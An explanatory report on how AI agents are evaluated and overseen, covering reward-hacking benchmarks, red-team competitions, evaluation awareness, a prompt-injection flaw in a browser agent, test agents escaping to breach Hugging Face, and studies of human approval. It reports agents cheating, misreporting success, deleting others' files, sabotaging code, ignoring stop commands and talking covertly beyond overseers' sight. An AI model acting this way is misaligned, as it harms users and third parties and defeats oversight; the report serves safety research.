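The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker has reports on 78 models and results from 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task to get credit for finishing it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of behaviour that Gray Swan counts as cheating: tampering with whatever scores the agent's work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

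In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful, so neither a refusal test nor a prompt injection test would have caught the problem.

Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. These are some of the results:

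| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

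The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise. Differences near the top are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Fable 5.2. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average led it to expect. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so buyers can check for this.

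Other cheating tests give very different rates. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates across 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI caught every model it tested attempting to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action an agent takes to achieve the task's goal as cheating. The models often did not admit to cheating when AISI's testers asked them about it afterwards.

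The highest figure comes from METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and Astra's 0.8% is not an estimate of the chance that it will cheat on someone's actual work.

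### Models and finished products

Gray Swan lists its results by model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, rather than by product, such as Codex. The tracker's main page doesn't name the scaffold, so the scores apply to models working as agents in Gray Swan's environments. In the build cache scenario, a product that asked before deleting shared files would have given someone a chance to save the file.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems and made cheating easy, for example by letting them edit the files that tested their work. They ran many models in one simple scaffold, then ran three coding agents as their developers supply them: Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. They saw explicit cheating by Codex and Claude Code, two of the agents that the AI Agent Index credits with a published safety evaluation. Gemini CLI isn't necessarily safer, since each product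 ran on a different model. The study shows that outsiders can test finished agents without the developer's help, at least when the agent is a coding tool that anyone can install.

Gray Swan is fairly independent, but not completely. It pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its test questions secret to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game but also harder for others to check.

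### Public attacks on agents

A developer's own testers may not think of the attacks that thousands of strangers would try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to break 22 AI agents in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants tried to make the agents violate their policies, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which over 60,000 (about 3.3%) worked. Nearly all the agents broke most of their policies within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

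Gray Swan has held 19 such competitions since September 2024. The latest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who took part | 4,508 |
| People who broke at least one model | 1,179 (26%) |
| Attempts, counted as messages to a model | 5.7 million |
| Successful attempts | 157,308 (2.8%) |
| Lowest success rate against a model | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Highest success rate against a model | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

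Comparing the 2.8% with the 3.3% from 2025 doesn't establish whether agents have become safer, because the models, targets and attackers all changed. The competitions also collect both prompt injections and attempts to get harmful answers, and participants put more effort into some models than others. It is more useful to compare models in the same round, where attacks succeeded about 38 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable.

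These competitions overstate the risk from a typical attacker, since three quarters of the November participants never succeeded. They may understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can keep using an attack that works.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

A safety score is less informative if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been sure it was being tested, but very few cases show how it acts without that suspicion.

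A measured failure rate combines two rates:

measured rate = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₂

Here s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, f₁ is how often it fails in those cases, and f₂ is how often it fails in the rest. In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 went outside its limits in 3.1% of scenarios. AISI's 96% figure for s comes from a different test, but suppose it applied here too. If suspicion made no difference, f₂ would also be 3.1%. If the model failed only when it suspected nothing, every failure would fall within the remaining 4% of scenarios, and f₂ would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or about 78%.

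The second case is extreme but consistent with the published score. A developer could narrow the range by reporting f₁ and f₂ separately. This would take a large test, because only 20 of every 500 scenarios would be free of suspicion.

It is also difficult to identify runs in which the model did not suspect a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic chose the main case studies for one of its audits from runs in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but acknowledges that this is far from conclusive.

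An agent that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. MIRI describes how Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. An agent that knows it is in a test may pursue the score more and follow the rules less, so it could fail more often than in ordinary work. A published score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the agent will fail in use.

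How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects that real requests are tests. If it often does, its good behaviour may carry over to real use. Testers can't find out how often it does from tests alone, because they would need the usage records that developers hold.

Evaluation awareness is a stronger argument against relying on any single score than against publishing scores. Readers can question the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 only because Anthropic published both models' figures.

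### The Comet flaws

The AI Agent Index rates Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, at L4 to L5 and found no published safety results for it. In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the competing browser maker Brave, reported a serious weakness in Comet. They found that instructions planted in a web page could make it act in accounts where its user was logged in, even though the user had only asked for a summary of the page.

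Brave told Perplexity about the problem in July, before making it public. After publication, Brave added that Perplexity's fix was incomplete. The report demonstrated the flaw but did not identify any victims.

A suitable test already existed, and OpenAI had published ChatGPT Agent's scores for resisting prompt injection in July 2025. Comet's users learned about the weakness from a competitor. A published evaluation of Comet would have given them some idea of the risk before they gave it access to their email. It would not necessarily have prevented the flaw, since ChatGPT Agent launched despite failing about a third of the cases in OpenAI's hardest test.

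### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into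 OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, gives a fuller account. In late May, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the behavior was, and the tests resumed. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published a separate investigation the same day. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board.

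No published evaluation covered the system responsible. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that caused most of the damage, so neither a system card nor the AI Agent Index would have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had published safety results, but it was running without the safeguards that customers get.

The closest published test may be the one in the first Codex addendum, which checked whether the agent admitted that a task was impossible. Before the intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the cyber test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The Codex test scored the honesty of the agent's final answer, so it would have missed the more dangerous problem of what an agent does before it gives up.

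Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### Incidents during outside evaluations

Outside testers have caused incidents too. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, describes three in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They happened in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation that involved another organisation, Trajectory Labs. The agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

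Epoch AI's summary names the evaluator but does not name a model, so readers cannot tell which system card should have covered the risk. The most similar tests in developers' reports check whether an agent stays inside its sandbox, but not what it would do to a third party's website if it got out.

UK AISI had a similar problem in July and published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It found 19 cases in which agents went beyond the scope of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol. If no run involved both models, Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of the 43 runs that used it, or about one in five. That is still a poor estimate of how often the model oversteps, because most of the cases came from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

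### Why incident counts give no rates

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they kept each event for which they had a source and a supporting quotation. A second person then checked every record.

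It is tempting to divide the incidents by the number of agents, or to compare one developer's total with another's. But the number of incidents in any registry depends on several things:

recorded incidents = runs × failure rate × share that someone notices × share that reach the registry

The registry gives only the number of recorded incidents. Nobody outside the developers knows how many runs there were, and companies vary greatly in how many failures they detect and report. A developer that monitors its agents closely and reports its mistakes will have more incidents on record than one that does neither, even if their agents fail equally often. A record can also describe anything from a single lost file to an attack on thousands of people.

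The registry covers both real incidents and flaws found by researchers, and many of its records involve no harm. In one record, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. In another, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, with no documented victim. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of real attacks and accidents, but in only 5 of the 285 records of flaws and demonstrations that researchers reported. The overall share with harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many of the records came from researchers.

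The same problem makes autonomy look more dangerous than the data can show. Kumar and colleagues label each record by how independently the agent acted in the event. The table covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action:

| Autonomy in the event | All records with harm | Real attacks and accidents with harm | Flaws and demonstrations with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 1 of 76 (1%) |
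| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 0 of 23 (0%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 (77%) | 0 of 117 (0%) |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 (91%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

The share of records with harm rises from 8% to 54% in the second column, but most of that rise disappears when real events and researchers' findings are counted separately. Over half the records of fully autonomous agents are real attacks or accidents, compared with 8% of the records of assistants. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but this comparison can't establish that it does.

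A single source can also shift the results. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding them raises the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn against using the registry to rank companies. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in how serious the problem looks.

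Different collection rules produce very different totals. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 incidents, more than seven times as many as the registry. It collects users' posts from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News and uses a language model to classify them, without verifying that the events happened. It rates 79% of the incidents as negligible or minor.

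Even the larger total is incomplete. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found signs that agents had been using a public web security service to get around restrictions since at least March 2026. That is at least two months before the earliest agent incidents previously reported from that year's wave. The agents also tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers link some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. These events might have gone uncounted if outsiders hadn't searched the service's records.

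To calculate a rate, researchers need a known set of runs. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from logs collected by Baumann and colleagues and some from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. Severe cases of an agent evading oversight and of an agent overstating its success each appeared in about 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. These rates may not hold for other users, but unlike incident counts, they can be compared across years.

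The registry is better suited to finding gaps in tests. It contains 92 accidents that involved no attacker, such as destructive commands and messages that nobody asked the agent to publish. InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injection cases, tests for none of these because every case starts with an attacker. A high score on it therefore doesn't show whether an agent will delete a customer's database by mistake.

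### Do agents with published evaluations fare better?

There is some evidence that developers who publish longer safety reports do better in outside tests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the longest reports, and their models have the seven lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. xAI's Grok 4.7 had the second-highest rate, and none of the four evaluations that the AI Agent Index credited was xAI's.

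Better disclosure does not consistently go with better scores. Google's models range from 8.0%, a fairly good score, to 62.8%, the worst, under the same company's disclosure practices. Anthropic's Opus 5 has a system card but cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection.

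OpenAI and Anthropic appear in several of the most serious incident reports, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But these companies also run many agents, test them on dangerous tasks and face close scrutiny. Perplexity and HubSpot may have had fewer incidents, or people may have noticed fewer of them.

Even a clear difference between agents with and without published evaluations would have several possible explanations. Testing an agent may lead its developer to fix problems. Developers may also be more willing to publish when the results are good, and a company with a large safety team can produce both better safeguards and longer reports. Researchers could separate these explanations by following agents before and after their developers started publishing evaluations.

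A simpler first step would be to run the same tests on all 13 agents at a frontier level of autonomy, in the form that customers use. With so few agents, a simple pass or fail would not settle much. Suppose five of the 13 failed, and all five were among the nine without a published evaluation. If publication had nothing to do with safety, the chance of all five falling in that group would still be about one in ten:

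(9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (13 × 12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 9.8%

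## Studies of human oversight of autonomous agents

If an L4 agent asks before it deletes a database, its safety depends partly on whether the user reads the request. In an experiment by Anthropic, people approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Most tests of agents leave the user out, so they don't measure how well people perform their role at a given autonomy level.

### What a person can still do as autonomy rises

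Of the forms of oversight in this table, only the last two remain at L5:

| Form of oversight | What the overseer needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | What the action will change | Approval becomes a habit, and nobody considers the steps together |
| Approve consequential actions | Why the agent stopped, and what the alternatives are | The agent doesn't recognise an action as consequential |
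| Watch live | The agent's plan and its current action | The screen changes too fast, or the overseer looks away |
| Read logs afterwards | Every action, its result and the agent's assumptions | Small errors disappear in long logs, and some harm is already permanent |
| Switch the agent off | That something is wrong, and what is half finished | Nobody notices in time, or the agent keeps going |

People can also control an agent before it starts. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described setting limits on an agent and drafting plans with it, as well as watching it and reviewing its work.

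A command's text may not reveal its effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. The agent runs the tool, which also overwrites a source file. In another, a database update drops three tables. Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed both commands, and a person who saw only the text would probably have done the same. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In both examples, the report was enough to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to do the job.

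Approving steps one at a time can also hide their combined effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and publishes the file. *When AI agents fail, people ask the wrong question about why*, from Tech Policy Press, says a record could show 47 approvals without showing the outcome.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. The manipulation succeeded less often with supervision in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because people stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page, and several missed some of the agent's actions because the screen changed so quickly. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too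 much of it.

Reviewing logs cannot undo an agent's irreversible actions, such as sending an email. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when the agent can do serious, irreversible harm. Approval requests can also come too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a request made after an irreversible action is only a notification.

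Stopping an agent can be difficult. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to. A typed instruction works only if the model follows it, so a dependable stop control has to be outside the model.

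### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an agent takes N actions, a share h of which are harmful. A person reviews a share r of the actions and catches a share d of the harmful ones they review. The number of harmful actions that get through is:

N × h × (1 − r × d)

The table uses invented numbers. The agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 1% are harmful. An inattentive reviewer spends five seconds on each action and catches 15% of the harmful ones, while a careful reviewer spends a minute on each and catches 90%.

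| Strategy | Harmful actions reviewed | Harmful actions that get through | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 10 | 10 | None |
| Inattentive review of all 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 8.5 | 83 minutes |
| Careful review of 100 chosen at random | 1 of 10 | 9.1 | 100 minutes |
| Careful review of 100 chosen by a good filter | 8 of 10 | 2.8 | 100 minutes |

Careful review of a few random actions does slightly worse here than inattentive review of everything. The improvement in the last row comes from choosing the right actions to review. In that row, r must be the share of *harmful* actions that the person reviews (80%), because the filter picks them out more often than harmless ones. Even if the filter sent the careful reviewer only two of the ten harmful actions, fewer would get through than with inattentive review of all 1,000.

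The formula also treats d as fixed, but people may catch less as review requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this and finds that, beyond some point, people catch fewer harmful actions when they are asked for more reviews. The rate at which people tire in the simulation is assumed, and as of June 2026 its authors knew of no measurements of fatigue in people reviewing agents' actions.

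### Experiments with human overseers

Few controlled studies have so far examined how people supervise AI agents, and most are small. The largest described here is Anthropic's, published two months after that simulation. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

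That decline is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and programmers might check a command more carefully if it could delete a week of their work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study in which 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

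A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had visibly failed. When a correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. This second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. More experience with AI agents didn't help participants find defects, but better Python skills did.

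A clearer interface doesn't necessarily help people find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, a browser agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of them noticed.

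For the last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People worked slightly faster with it, but they rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, old and new. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. Some participants had trusted the agent because its process looked reasonable, and a list of completed requirements may have strengthened that impression.

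Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these excessive ones. In a second group, a model allowed the actions it judged safe and sent the rest to the user to decide. It sent all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46% of them. Having only 10 requests to answer instead of 18 didn't make them stricter.

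A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. It blocked the least, about 40%. For most rules, people chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive because nobody had requested it.

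Sabotage may be the hardest problem for human overseers to catch. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, over 100 developers each worked with one of four frontier models on a roughly five-hour coding task, and 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage. The study attributes this to minimal code review, plausible cover stories and too much trust in the agent.

| Study | Overseers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
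|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding With "Enemy"* | Over 100 developers | Sabotage during a long coding task | 6% of developers |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary requests | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew basic Python | Hidden defects in finished code | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology workers | Wrong answers from a browser agent | 54% |
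| Yan | 113 people outside the software industry | Actions beyond the user's request | 40% to 60%, depending on the permission system |

These rates come from very different tasks, so they don't give a general detection rate. They may also depend on whether people know to look for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game about spotting dangerous commands. Players caught about two thirds of the threats over 40,000 plays, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The game wasn't a controlled study, but its players knew to look for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code.

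### Automated approval

With automated approval, a second model makes most of the decisions the user would otherwise make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. File searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For riskier actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page can directly influence its decision. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to proceed.

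Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, have similar systems. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested all three. Their error rates are much higher than Anthropic's:

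| Test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of Claude Code overstepping | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls |
| Anthropic, artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Same test as above |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to its paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
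| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history to do so.

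The actions in Yang and colleagues' test were harder to judge because they looked like part of the job. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but didn't say whose files it could delete. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the checker approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had found, so the checker couldn't reliably enforce it.

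Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the project the agent could touch. With this sentence, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted ones. When the agents repeated the full tasks with these sentences, they attempted no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key and real users may not think of every limit. Still, stating the limits helped much more consistently than switching to a stronger model. Switching Claude Code's checker to Claude Opus 5.5 cut its misses from 10 of 24 actions to 1, but only because Opus 5.5 refused to give a verdict on any action that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

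Automated review may also help against prompt injection. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each model, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so there was little for it to prevent. Codex provides better evidence that automated review helps, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with review.

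### The dispute over approving every action

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Its strongest evidence is an experiment in which auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 143. Auto mode had allowed only six of the commands the testers blocked. If a command had needed approval from both, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely above auto mode's 89.0%.

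Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skills that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from older research on automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate friction at important moments and help users regain their understanding of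 what the agent is doing, and that employers rotate reviewers and preserve their skills. The paper reviews other research, so it doesn't show how well these measures would work with current agents.

Both sides agree that people often approve requests without reading them properly, but they disagree about what should replace these approvals. Anthropic expects users who approve fewer actions individually to monitor the agent instead, and cites as evidence that experienced users interrupt it more often. But its own testers usually missed a command even when they were shown it and asked to approve it. They would probably be no better at spotting it while monitoring an agent that didn't pause for approval.

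People do seem more willing to reject larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of those rejections will reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that users think more carefully about plans than about single actions. This extra care may have limited benefit, though, since in Yan's study people given fewer and riskier requests still approved nearly half of the excessive ones.

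Overall, the evidence supports both Anthropic's doubts about having users approve every action and its critics' doubts about relying on users to monitor instead. A good automated reviewer is probably safer than a person who clicks "approve" by habit. But Anthropic says that someone who carefully checks every action could be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

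### What a developer would have to publish

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring how well people detect problems and intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they can recover from the harm. To choose a safe level of autonomy for a particular job, a user would need these facts about the agent:

- How many actions it takes in a typical session, and which ones run without approval under the default settings.
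- How often it attempts something harmful or outside the request, both in ordinary work and under attack.
- What share of harmful actions real users catch when they receive requests at the product's normal rate.
- What share an automated reviewer misses, and how many permitted actions it blocks, for each type of action and with the number of cases.
- Whether an approval request shows the action's likely effects or only its text.
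- How quickly the agent stops on command, what keeps running afterwards, and which actions the user can reverse.

The first four would let users put realistic numbers into the approval formula. The last two would help them judge whether they could spot a mistake and how much harm it would do. A programmer who can restore any file in seconds might accept a reviewer that misses one harmful action in six. A finance team whose agent sends payments would have good reason to keep having a person approve each payment, if there are few enough for that person to read.

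## Laws and reporting formats for agent evaluations

California, New York and the EU have laws on advanced AI, but none requires a company to publish a safety evaluation of an AI agent. The laws mainly regulate foundation models. The developer of a model such as GPT or Claude must report on its risks, but a company that builds an agent on that model usually does not have to.

### What the laws require

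California's law is SB 53, and the legal archive AGORA has its text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of it. The current wording is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU has its AI Act and a voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. This was the position on 5 December 2026:

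| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety chapter covers those that pose systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | Releasing a new or substantially modified model | The same | Placing a model on the EU market |
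| What the public gets | A safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The same | A summary, where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What only the regulator gets | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The full model report; the gravest incidents within two or five days |
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

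The American reports concern extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An agent might do either of the last two, so a serious assessment would probably have to test the model with tools. But the harm from an agent forwarding one customer's emails to a stranger, or deleting a company's database, falls far below the threshold.

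Developers also have a lot of freedom in what they report. SB 53 requires them to summarize their assessments and the results, but not to state the number of trials or the tools the model had. They must state how much outside evaluators were involved, and could comply by stating that none were. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years.

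SB 53's definition of an AI model could include agents, because it covers any "machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and can influence its environment. However, the reporting duty applies only to foundation models above the computing threshold. It arises when a developer makes the model available to others, including for "combination with other software". A scaffold fits that phrase well, so the duty probably applies to the model rather than the agent.

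### A browser agent built on another company's model

Suppose a company with 40 employees builds a browser agent that shops, books travel and answers email without asking its user for anything. The agent uses a large developer's model through an API.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model. If a smaller company builds a browser agent on that model and has trained no frontier model itself, it has no duties under the law, however much autonomy it gives the agent. The developer doesn't have to update its report when the browser comes out, because the model hasn't changed. If the browser company fine-tunes the model, a court might treat it as a frontier developer, since the computing threshold counts later fine-tuning together with the original training run. Even then, its revenue would be too low for the risk assessment duties, and it would only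 have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

The RAISE Act gives the same result, but it lets the office that will administer it consider further publication requirements, so the office could perhaps ask large developers for results on agents. The office would have more trouble requiring them from the browser company, because the Act's duties fall on companies that train frontier models.

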